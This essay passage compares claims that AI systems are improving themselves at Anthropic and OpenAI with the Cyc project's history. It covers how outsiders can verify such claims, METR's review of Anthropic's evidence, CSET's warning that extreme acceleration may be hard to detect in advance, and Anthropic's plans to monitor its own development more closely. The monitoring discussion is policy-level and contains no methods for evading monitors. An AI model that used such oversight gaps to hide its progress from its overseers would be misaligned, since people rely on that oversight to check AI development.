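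Current AI at least has a mechanism by which gains can feed further gains. Claude writes code and runs experiments that go into the next Claude, so an improvement in one model can help improve its successor. By contrast, the facts that Cyc found on the web hardly improved its reading. But the argument that AI will keep improving itself has the same form as Lenat's. It starts from the reasonable claim that a better system learns or works faster, and moves to the claim that this effect is strong enough to keep the process going by itself. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, and the turning point may again be hard to see before it arrives. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance. It adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on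 what companies choose to release.

Outsiders had to depend on private evidence with Cyc too, because its customers evaluated it privately and published nothing. Anthropic let METR examine its evidence and publish a conclusion that contradicted the company's August position. Cycorp never did that, but outsiders still have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't read. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A report of rapid progress might attract investors, but it could equally bring regulation, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic had more reason to overstate its progress or understate it.

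OpenAI has a better record on dates than Lenat, whose dates only moved later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and the company announced it on time. But OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and declared the result, and the phrase "well-defined research tasks" is open to wide interpretation. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, has the same weakness unless somebody outside the company sets the tasks beforehand.

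Anthropic has set itself a clearer threshold: AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November report that it had. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the same data are consistent with either answer. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.
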